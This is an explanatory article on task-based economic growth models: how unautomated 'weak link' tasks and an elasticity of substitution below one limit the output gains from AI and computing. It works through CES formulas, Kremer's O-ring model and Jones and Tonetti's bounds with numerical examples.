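# Growth models in which unautomated tasks limit output

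## The concepts these models use

In task-based growth models, a country's output depends on many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Economists have built these models since the late 1990s to study automation, and now use them to ask how much artificial intelligence could raise growth. The models have to explain why US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since the 1870s, even though computing has become far cheaper since the 1970s.

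Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. The decline has since slowed for ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost fell roughly a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, with nearly all of the fall before 2015. Specialised AI chips have kept improving quickly, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

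In these models, unautomated tasks limit output because tasks depend on one another. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but, in Jones's example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Once calculation is cheap, more of it adds little, and output is limited by how quickly the person can decide. Economists call an essential task a weak link when its low output limits total output, however much is produced by the other tasks. As computing gets cheaper, it also takes a smaller share of total spending, so very fast progress in computing affects a shrinking part of the economy. In these models, growth speeds up a great deal only when machines take over nearly all the weak links.

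Flat growth is weaker evidence for this story than it first looks, because other stories fit it. Jones allows that electricity, engines and semiconductors may be what kept growth from slowing, in which case computers did a lot and the 2 percent line hides it. Measurement is another candidate. Coyle and Hampton found that the official US price index for chips missed much of the fall in computing costs up to 2015, which means that official statistics understated the growth in real output. (They still conclude that computing power is not what holds productivity back, and point to organisational change and the other investments that firms must make alongside it. Those look a lot like weak links.)

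More direct evidence comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which reports that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing substituted easily for everything else, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

### Tasks and production functions

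A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy or a firm gets from its inputs. The textbook version has two inputs, Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. Task models put a layer in between: capital and labour produce tasks, and tasks together produce output. Jones and Tonetti write the output of a single task i as

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

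Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour used in the task, and each ψ is a productivity, the number of units of the task that one unit of capital or labour produces. Because the two terms are added, machines can completely replace workers within the task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper per unit of the task.

In these models, whether a firm automates a task depends on cost as well as technical possibility. Suppose a scanner costs $30 an hour to rent and processes 60 forms an hour, while a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes 30. A form costs 50 cents by machine and about 67 cents by hand, so the firm automates. If the wage were $12, a form would cost 40 cents by hand and the firm would keep the clerk. The automated share, β, is the fraction of tasks that capital does. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use a simpler version, in which one unit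 of labour produces one unit of any unautomated task and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task.

The list of tasks in these models usually stays fixed, even though new kinds of work keep appearing. Jones and Tonetti handle this by defining tasks broadly, so that a new method counts as higher productivity in an old task. For example, "till the soil" is one task, which farmers once did by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

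### The CES formula and σ

The remaining step is to combine the tasks into total output. Most of this literature uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES:

$$Y = Z\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Y is total output, N is the number of tasks and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The weight αᵢ reflects the task's importance. Z multiplies everything and captures improvements not specific to any task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, measures how readily production shifts from one task to another when their relative price changes. If σ is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of a task raises its relative quantity by about half a percent. Some papers use ρ for the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, and some replace the sum with an integral over a continuum of tasks, which changes nothing important here.

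The formula raises each task's output to a power, takes a weighted sum, and then undoes the power. When the weights add up to one, the result is a kind of average, and the lower σ is, the closer that average is to the smallest task output. At σ = 0, total output equals the output of the scarcest task (a car needs four wheels, so a fifth adds nothing). As σ goes to infinity, the formula becomes an arithmetic mean, in which plenty of one task fully makes up for a lack of another.

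An insurance office, for example, might have two equally weighted tasks, pricing claims and inspecting damaged houses, each with an initial output of 1. Total output is also 1 for any value of σ. Computers then raise the output of claim pricing to 100, and later to a million, while the output of inspection stays at 1.

| σ | Total output when pricing reaches 100 | Total output when pricing reaches 1,000,000 | Pricing's share of spending when pricing reaches 100 |
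|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | about 250,500 | 91% |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in one task almost doubles output, and a further ten-thousandfold improvement adds almost nothing. The first improvement cuts the task's price relative to inspection ten-thousandfold, so its share of spending falls from half to about 1 percent. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, and the share of spending on the improving task falls. At σ = 1, the fall in price exactly offsets the rise in quantity, so spending shares stay constant and output keeps rising without limit, though more slowly than the improving task. (The formula divides by zero at exactly 1, so economists use its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the tasks together instead of adding them.) With σ above 1, spending shifts toward the cheaper task and output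 increasingly tracks that task's growth.

Nordhaus asks whether computing could set off ever faster growth, and for him the key question is whether σ lies above or below 1. If it is above 1, information substitutes easily for other inputs and growth rises, perhaps extremely fast. If it is below 1, better information technology eventually stops mattering for growth, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their main calculations, based on estimates that have problems.

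Machines can replace workers within a task even when the tasks themselves are complements. In the insurance office, a program may replace every person who prices claims, because capital and labour are perfect substitutes within that task. Pricing and inspection are still complements. Better software does not make inspectors more skilled, but it can raise their wages because inspection has become the scarce part of the job.

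### Cost shares and total factor productivity

The cost share of a task, input or factor is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Economists lean on cost shares heavily, because under competition they also measure how much output responds to an input. A firm that takes prices as given hires labour until the last hour brings in just what it costs. In symbols, w = P × ∂Y/∂L, where w is the wage, P is the price of output and ∂Y/∂L is the extra output from a little more labour. Multiplying both sides by L and dividing by PY gives

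$$\frac{wL}{PY} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L}\cdot\frac{L}{Y}$$

Labour's cost share equals the output elasticity of labour, the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti put the average labour share in the US private business sector for 1950–2023 at 0.65 and the capital share at 0.35. One percent more labour should then raise output by about 0.65 percent, and one percent more capital by about 0.35 percent.

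The same rule applies to tasks. At the start, claims pricing accounts for half of the insurance office's spending, and 1 percent more claims pricing raises output by half a percent. After the hundredfold improvement, with σ = 0.5, 1 percent more claims pricing raises output by about a hundredth of a percent.

The equality between shares and elasticities requires competition, because a firm with market power pays its inputs less than the value of what they add. A cost share also describes only small changes from the economy's current state. Multiplying today's share by a very large improvement gives the wrong answer unless σ equals 1, because otherwise the share changes as the improvement occurs.

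Total factor productivity, or TFP, builds on the same shares. Its growth is the part of output growth that more capital and more labour do not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

If output and capital both grow 3 percent in a year, labour grows 1 percent, and the capital and labour shares are 0.35 and 0.65, then the inputs account for 1.7 percentage points of output growth. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti find that TFP growth in US private business averaged 1.2 percent a year over 1950–2023. For the computer industry they find 12.8 percent a year over 1987–2017, so the opening puzzle also appears in TFP growth.

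Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, so it includes anything that raises output without adding inputs, as well as measurement error. In a task model, TFP can grow because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or because Z rises. TFP growth alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Balanced growth, levels and growth rates

Balanced growth means growth at a constant rate with constant capital and labour shares. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the rough stability of growth and of factor shares among the facts that a theory of growth should explain. Aghion and colleagues consider this a good description of the United States for most of the twentieth century, although the capital share has risen in recent years. Machines kept taking over tasks throughout that period, so anyone who models automation as steadily raising both the growth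 rate and the capital share has to explain why neither rose much. The opposite of balanced growth is explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and, in the extreme case, the model's output becomes infinite at a finite date.

William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow productivity growth, such as many services, expand. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

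A limit on output can be a cap on its level or on its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that changes the level. Productivity growth rose while people were adopting light bulbs and fell back once everyone had them, leaving output per hour permanently higher but growing no faster than before.

A one-off gain in output is easy to confuse with a permanent rise in growth. Suppose an economy grows 2 percent a year and a new technology adds 10 percent to output, spread over a decade. Growth runs at about 3 percent for those ten years and then returns to 2 percent. If growth instead rose to 3 percent permanently, the first ten years of data would look the same. Forty years later, the permanent rise would have put output about 63 percent above the old path, while the one-off gain would still be 10 percent.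 Loose wording adds to the confusion, since "AI will add 2 percent to GDP" describes a single gain and "AI will add 2 percentage points to growth" describes a gain that compounds every year.

The insurance office has both kinds of cap. While inspection stays at 1 and σ is 0.5, total output can never pass 2, so software can at most double the level, after which growth stops. If inspectors instead get 1 percent better at their work each year, the ceiling rises from 2 today to 2.02 next year and about 5.4 after a century. Output then has no fixed limit, and it can grow much faster than 1 percent for a while as cheap software spreads. It cannot do so in the long run, because the ceiling itself rises by only 1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti described the same outcome for a whole economy in their January 2026 draft, where long-run growth falls to the rate at which people improve if they keep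 even a small set of tasks for ever. The cap on growth holds only if people never give up those tasks. If machines later take over inspection as well, the ceiling disappears.

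## Why unlimited output of some tasks gives only a finite gain

The limit on the insurance office's output resembles an older idea in development economics. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) tried to explain why small differences in workers' skill might go with huge differences in income between countries. He modeled products that a mistake in any one task can ruin. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it was launched at a temperature that made one kind, the seals called O-rings, malfunction.

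### Kremer's O-ring model

In the model, a firm makes a product in n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of wrecking the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{a}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

Here k is capital, a sets how much capital matters, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The Π means that the qualities are multiplied together.

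If ten workers each do one task at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 percent of its full value. If nine of them become flawless, it keeps 95 percent. But if the tenth wrecks the product half the time, it keeps at most 50 percent on average, however good the other nine are. Small gaps in skill also compound. Over 20 tasks, the product keeps 82 percent of its value if every worker has a quality of 0.99, but only 36 percent if every worker has a quality of 0.95.

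Economists now use "weak links" both for Kremer's model and for CES models with σ below 1. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by Jones, also used complementary inputs to explain income gaps between countries. Output has a ceiling in both kinds of model, but for different reasons. In Kremer's model, the ceiling exists because nobody can do a task better than perfectly. His formula multiplies the qualities of tasks, much as the Cobb–Douglas function multiplies tasks at σ = 1, so if the quality of one task could rise without limit, output would too. In a CES model with σ below 1, the ceiling holds even if a task's output goes to infinity.

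Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace a good chef with two mediocre ones. In the CES task model, doubling the number of equally able workers on a task doubles its output. This difference matters once automation frees people to do other work.

### Deriving the maximum gain

Jones and Tonetti ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some fixed set of tasks. They sort all tasks into two groups. Group A has cost share s and becomes infinitely productive, while group R contains the remaining tasks and does not change. If each group counts as one large task, the CES formula becomes

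$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_A Y_A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_R Y_R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Under competition, each group's cost share equals its term on the right divided by the left-hand side. Group A's term is therefore a fraction s of the left-hand side, and group R's is a fraction 1 − s.

Now let the output of group A go to infinity. With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, and a negative power of an enormous number is almost zero, so group A's term disappears. Only group R's term is left, and it was 1 − s of the original total:

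$$\left(\frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = 1-s$$

Undoing the power gives the result:

$$\frac{Y_{new}}{Y_{old}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

In the insurance office, claims pricing accounted for half the spending and σ was 0.5, so the formula gives the same ceiling as before, a factor of 2.

Earlier papers, including the one by Aghion and colleagues, gave related results in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines do perfectly. That fraction is hard to observe, but cost shares are much easier to get because they come from what people pay. For a small cost share s, the formula gives a proportional gain of about σ/(1 − σ) times s, so at σ = 0.5 the gain is roughly the cost share itself.

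### Software and cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software and to cognitive work. Software accounts for around 2 percent of US GDP. Labour receives roughly two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for tasks a remote worker with a computer could do, so cognitive work accounts for one third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (one third of GDP) |
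|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

(At σ = 0.3 Jones and Tonetti print 18 percent for cognitive work, but their formula gives just under 19.)

In a talk in May 2026, Jones generalized the software result into a rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share, so infinite software would make people just 2 percent richer. The rule holds only near σ = 0.5. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti use in their main calculations, the gain is less than half as large, and at 0.75 it is three times as large.

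It is tempting to dismiss these examples because nothing is infinitely productive. But, as with claims pricing, a finite improvement already gets most of the gain. If the output of group A rises by a factor g instead of going to infinity, total output changes by the factor

$$\left[(1-s) + s\,g^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of all cognitive tasks raises GDP by about 14 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by just under 19 percent, and all further increases together add only about a tenth of a percentage point. So if the formula describes the economy, GDP will be nearly the same whether AI becomes ten times or ten thousand times as productive as people at a fixed set of tasks.

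The inputs are more doubtful. The 2 percent share for software counts only the industry that publishes it, so it leaves out programmers employed by banks and hospitals. Doubling the share to 4 percent would only roughly double the gain, though, which would still be small. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only the tasks software does today. Cheap programming may also let machines take over other tasks, such as scheduling or bookkeeping. The cost share in the formula would then have to include those tasks, and it could be much more than 2 percent.

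The gain also becomes extremely sensitive to σ as σ approaches 1. Unlimited cognitive work raises output to 3.4 times its old level at σ = 0.75, but to about 38 times at σ = 0.9. The second gain is still finite, but it is so large that it hardly looks like a limit.

### When freed workers move

Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes", so the output of the remaining tasks stays constant. This assumption is reasonable for the first weeks after a breakthrough but strange over a decade, because the people who used to do the automated tasks become available for other work.

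In the insurance office, suppose people did both tasks at the start, with equal numbers of staff pricing claims and inspecting houses. Software then makes pricing effectively unlimited, so the pricing staff have no work left. If they all stay idle, the ceiling is still 2, but if they all retrain and become as good as the existing inspectors, inspection doubles and the ceiling rises to 4.

The same thing happens in a whole economy. Suppose that labour does every task at the start, that all tasks are alike, and that any worker can do any of them equally well. Machines then take over a fraction s of the tasks and become infinitely productive at them. The whole workforce spreads over the remaining 1 − s, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produces that much more. This multiplies the earlier gain:

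$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}} \times \frac{1}{1-s} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The exponent has gone up by 1. An appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper has the same exponent in a formula for how automation makes labour more productive by concentrating it on fewer tasks. Their account of past US growth relies on that effect.

| σ | One third automated, workers stay idle | One third automated, workers move | 95% automated, workers stay idle | 95% automated, workers move |
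|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 20 | 400 |

Each entry is output as a multiple of its old level. At σ = 0, the most extreme case of weak links, automating 95 percent of tasks adds no output if displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the unautomated tasks, output rises twentyfold, because those tasks were limiting output and now have 20 times as many workers.

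Jones and Tonetti use the smaller exponent even when they discuss the long run. In one scenario in the March 2026 version of their paper, people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, and infinite automation of the rest multiplies output by 20 to the power σ/(1 − σ), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3. This figure applies if the people who lose the other 95 percent of tasks never work again. The formula in their own appendix gives a factor of 72 at the same σ if labour did every task at the start. Output still has a ceiling for a given workforce and skill level, but people who became 72 times richer would probably not consider the economy held back.

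Jones says in the talk that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The size of the effect similarly depends on whether the freed workers move to the other three links. With equal cost shares and σ = 0.3, output rises to about 2.3 times its original level if they stay idle and about 15 times if they move.

In real economies, capital already does some of the work. In the cognitive-work example, it earns a third of GDP and physical labour earns another third. Suppose all cognitive workers move into physical tasks, doubling the workforce there, while the stock of existing machines stays the same. At σ = 0.3, output then rises by a factor of about 1.5, because the existing machines have become a weak link too. If saving later lets the stock of machines grow in line with output, the factor rises to about 2.7. So on Jones and Tonetti's own assumptions about σ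 and cost shares, the 19 percent gain they highlight is low for anything but the short run.

How much of this gain is realised depends on how easily people can change jobs. *GATE* (2025), a large simulation model of AI automation, treats the speed of this movement and σ as the two main determinants of how much unautomated tasks limit growth. It assumes a social planner can reassign the entire human workforce across the remaining tasks at every moment. This weakens the limit as much as labour movement can, so the limit would be stronger if workers moved more slowly.

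Even partial movement of workers into the remaining tasks raises output a great deal when automation is extensive. If machines do 95 percent of tasks and only a tenth of the displaced workers move to the rest, each remaining task has 2.9 times as many workers as before, and output at σ = 0.3 rises about tenfold. The same calculation applies if workers are less productive in their new jobs, since ten people who are each a tenth as productive as the incumbents add as much as one who is equally productive. When machines do only a third of tasks, fewer workers are displaced. If half of them move, output rises to about 1.5 times its original level, assuming labour did every task at the start.

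Some tasks do not benefit from extra people, however gradually they are added. For example, adding fifty surgeons to an operating theatre does not improve the operation. This is Kremer's point that more workers cannot substitute for better ones. For such tasks, the smaller exponent may be more accurate even in the long run.

### What happens when a task gets worse

The weak-link formula also applies to losses, which can be far bigger than the gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's example of tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. A tenfold rise in these tasks' productivity adds less than 1 percent to output, while a tenfold fall immediately cuts it by 68 percent. The loss is so large because a task's share of spending grows as the task becomes scarcer.

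The loss depends heavily on σ. The formula for a change by a factor g gives a loss of 68 percent at σ = 0.2 and 39 percent at σ = 0.3. Even 39 percent is very large for tasks that account for 1 percent of spending.

The loss on impact is the loss before any workers change tasks. If labour does all the tasks and can move freely, workers go to the failing task until its share of the workforce has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent, and at σ = 0.3 output ends up only 5 or 6 percent below its old level. In a breakdown that lasts hours, nobody has time to move. Neely describes a failure in the system that calculates aircraft weight and balance at the airline Delta, which delayed more than 1,000 flights while crews used manual workarounds. A loss that lasts for years would give people time to adjust, so it should do much less damage relative to its size.

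### Freed time inside a firm

A worker can also move between tasks without changing jobs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses Kremer's model, in which task qualities multiply, and gives each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. This avoids part of Kremer's objection that quantity can't substitute for quality, because an extra hour from a good chef may improve a dish even if a second, worse chef would not.

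In a hypothetical example, an analyst has eight hours to produce a report made up of four tasks, and a task that gets h hours has quality h/(h + 1). Two hours on each task gives each a quality of 0.67, and multiplying the four qualities gives the report about 20 percent of the value of a perfect one. The firm then buys software that does one task with quality 0.6, slightly below the analyst's 0.67. The analyst can now spend two and two-thirds hours on each of the other three tasks, which raises their quality to 0.73. The report's value rises to 23 percent, although a manager who compared the software with the analyst only on that one task would have rejected it.

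This is why Gans and Goldfarb argue that firms are mistaken to decide on automation task by task. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and a firm may need to automate several at once for the gain to exceed the cost. Suppose the software in the example is perfect at every task but costs 0.2 per task, where a perfect report is worth 1. Automating one task raises the report's value by only 0.187, so a firm that tries the software on a single task will conclude that it is a waste of money. Automating three tasks raises the value by 0.69 and costs 0.6. The analyst keeps the fourth task because automating it would add only 0.11, less than the 0.2 it would cost.

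Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. The economist David Autor drew the same lesson from Kremer in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. If this is right, the usual indices of job "exposure" to AI overstate job losses, because they add up the risk for each task as if the tasks were independent. An index might rate the analyst's job as 75 percent automatable and count it as mostly lost, even though the analyst now spends the whole day on the one task that limits the report.

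The result is theoretical, and it shows only that wages can rise, not that they will. Jones gives radiologists as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are more radiologists today and they earn more. This fits the focus mechanism, because reading scans is only part of their job. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that demand for scans grew and software has not yet taken over much of the reading. By contrast, Jones expects Uber drivers' wages to fall if machines take over every task in the job, because drivers would have no remaining task to put their time into.

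## How steady automation can produce steady growth

The gains in the previous section came from automating a fixed set of tasks once. But machines have been taking over tasks for at least two centuries, and each gain can begin before the last one is complete. A model of this process should reproduce the roughly constant growth and stable income shares that Kaldor listed, but an early and influential model does not.

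### Automation when σ equals 1

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) is mainly about why some countries are so much richer than others. In Zeira's model, new machines save labour but need more capital. Only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the gap between those countries and the rest.

Aghion and colleagues use a stripped-down version to study growth over time. It multiplies tasks together, which is the σ = 1 case, and each task uses either labour or capital. If firms divide their capital and labour among the tasks in the best way, total output is, up to a constant,

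$$Y = Z K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

As before, Z represents improvements that are not specific to any task. The exponent α is the combined weight of the automated tasks, and under competition it also equals the capital share.

Suppose Z grows at a rate g and the population is constant. Higher productivity raises output, people invest a fixed fraction of the extra output, and the new capital raises output again. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth equals g plus α times itself, which gives

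$$g_Y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

With g at 1 percent, the economy grows 1.5 percent a year when α is one third and 3 percent when α is two thirds. More automation therefore raises both growth and the capital share, but this did not happen in the United States for most of the twentieth century. A slowdown in Z could have offset the effect on growth, but not the effect on the capital share, which depends only on α in this model.

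### The same tasks when σ is below 1

Aghion and colleagues keep Zeira's tasks but combine them with the CES formula, with σ below 1. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. If all tasks are alike, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Leaving out Z for now, output is

$$Y = \left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

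Collecting the β terms turns this into an ordinary two-input formula:

$$Y = \left[(BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (CL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \quad B = \left(\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \quad C = \left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

B and C measure how much each unit of capital or labour counts. When σ is below 1, a rise in β lowers B and raises C, so automation affects output in the same way as worse machines and better workers would. Economists call this capital-depleting and labour-augmenting. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, and the loss from having less capital per task outweighs the gain from using capital in more tasks. The opposite happens with labour, because the same workers now cover fewer tasks. When σ is above 1, a rise in β raises B and lowers C.

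At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple enough to check by hand:

$$Y = \frac{1}{\beta^2/K + (1-\beta)^2/L}$$

When the automated share of tasks rises from a half to three quarters, B falls from 4 to about 1.8 and C rises from 4 to 16. In an economy with 10 units of capital for each unit of labour, this raises output per unit of labour from 3.6 to 8.4.

If the economy had only one unit of capital for each unit of labour, the same change would cut output from 2 to 1.6. Automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour, a condition Aghion and colleagues state in a footnote. Firms in the economy with less capital would not automate anyway, because machines would cost more than workers.

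The labour-augmenting result matters because of a theorem that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961. Roughly, the theorem is that balanced growth requires technical progress that acts like an increase in the number of workers. Taken literally, this is odd, since most visible progress consists of better machinery. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a public evaluation commissioned by The Unjournal, Trammell (2023) calls it absurd to picture workers getting ever faster while machines stay the same. In the task model, the effective number of workers grows because they concentrate on fewer tasks, so the workers themselves do not have to change.

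### The race between automation and falling prices

Dividing capital's share of income by labour's share gives

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

The first term rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as capital per worker grows, because automated products get cheaper and, with σ below 1, their share of spending shrinks. Here is the same economy at σ = 0.5, first with more automation and then with more capital:

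| Automated share | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Capital ÷ output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 75% | 10 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 47% |
| 75% | 50 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 15% |
| 75% | 90 | 14.5 | 6.2 | 9% |

The burst of automation raises capital's share fivefold, and a ninefold increase in capital then returns the share to its original level. Whether the share rises or falls at any time depends on the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues say that economists know too little to derive that pace from inventors' incentives, so the paper's calculations use chosen paths for β.

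The economist Thomas Piketty documented that capital's share of income and the ratio of capital to output have risen together. In a CES formula with a fixed β, that can happen only if capital and labour are substitutes (σ above 1), and Piketty accepted that they are, despite considerable evidence against it. In the task model, both can rise while σ stays below 1, as they do between the first and third rows, because β also rises. Trammell considers this one of the model's main strengths and regrets that the chapter hardly discusses it.

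Benzell (2023), the chapter's other Unjournal reviewer, doubts that there is anything to reconcile. *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* argues that profits have risen and physical capital's share has fallen. The usual statistics count both as "capital". If Benzell is right, the rising capital share is weak evidence for the task model, although we would still expect machines' share to fall if σ is below 1 and capital grows faster than automation.

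### When machines take over a constant fraction of what remains

In the case that gives balanced growth, machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining labour tasks each year. The number of newly automated tasks keeps shrinking, and β approaches 1 without reaching it. B then settles at 1, since there is hardly anything left for capital to spread into. C keeps growing at the rate x/(1 − σ), and so does output in the long run:

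$$g_Y = \frac{x}{1-\sigma} = x + \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}x$$

The first term on the right comes from displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks, and the second is the gain automation would bring even if those workers stayed idle.

To find the capital share, let s be the fraction of output that people invest and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. On a balanced path, investment has to replace worn-out machines and also make the stock grow at the same rate as output. The ratio of capital to output therefore settles at s/(g_Y + δ), and the capital share approaches

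$$\left(\frac{s}{g_Y+\delta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, investment is 20 percent of output, depreciation is 5 percent and x is 1 percent. Growth is then 0.01/0.5, or 2 percent a year. The ratio of capital to output settles at investment divided by the sum of growth and depreciation, which is 0.20/0.07, or about 2.9. The capital share is 1 divided by that ratio, or 0.35. Labour receives the other 65 percent even as the fraction of tasks it performs goes to zero. Aghion and colleagues get nearly the same result in their main simulation, with growth of 2 percent and a capital share of about a third.

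In this example, when machines do 99 percent of the tasks, people earn nearly two thirds of all income by doing the remaining 1 percent. Each of their tasks receives almost 190 times as much spending as an automated one. The tasks people do still limit output, and everything else has become cheap relative to their time.

The economy takes a very long time to get there. If it starts with no automation and almost no capital, machines do 63 percent of tasks after a century, but capital's share of income is only about 14 percent. After two centuries the figures are 86 percent and 26 percent. Growth settles down much sooner than the income shares do, and is already 1.8 percent a year by the end of the first century. The model therefore fits the twentieth-century United States, where capital's share was stable at about a third, only if machines already did most tasks. Whether they did depends on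 what counts as a task. In his slides on the model, Jones asks what fraction of tasks machines do today, and leaves the question open.

In the example, a task automated at the end of the first century immediately loses about nine tenths of its share of spending. Its share then rises slowly, because capital has to spread over more and more tasks. Its price falls relative to wages but not relative to the average price of output. This differs from the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, which describes farming and other sectors that automated early as losing their share of GDP over time while their prices fall. An automated sector's share would keep shrinking only if its machines also got better, which this version of the model rules out.

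### How fast automation can go

Faster automation raises growth in this model, but only up to a point. The table shows the economy's long-run outcomes with σ held at 0.5, investment at 20 percent and depreciation at 5 percent.

| Remaining tasks automated each year (x) | Output growth | Wage growth | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 45% |
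| 4% | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 100% |

Capital accumulation limits growth to 15 percent a year. Even if machines did everything, and each unit of capital produced one unit of output a year, people would invest 20 percent of output and lose 5 percent of the capital stock, so capital and output could grow no faster. At x = 7.5 percent, the effective supply of labour also grows at 15 percent a year. If x is higher, labour becomes plentiful relative to machines, and the supply of machines limits output.

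This agrees with footnote 8 of the chapter, which credits the economist Pascual Restrepo with the point. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, the capital share goes to 1 and the economy behaves like an "AK" model, in which output is proportional to capital.

Wages can keep growing even with a capital share of 100 percent. At x = 10 percent, they still grow 10 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but output grows faster, so their share of it shrinks toward zero. Wages stop growing only at x = 15 percent. If machines became able to take over tasks even faster than that, firms would not adopt them as quickly, because people would be cheaper.

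Benzell's main criticism is that the chapter holds investment constant as a share of output. In the models Benzell prefers, young people save out of their wages and old people spend. Automation moves income from the young to the old, which reduces saving, and in some cases output ends up lower than without the new technology. In the example, a drop in investment from 20 to 10 percent of output would leave growth at 2 percent but double the capital share to 70 percent, because scarcer machines earn more. Growth would slow only if investment fell below 7 percent of output. The growth result is therefore fairly robust to Benzell's criticism, at least at today's pace of growth, but the result about income shares is not.

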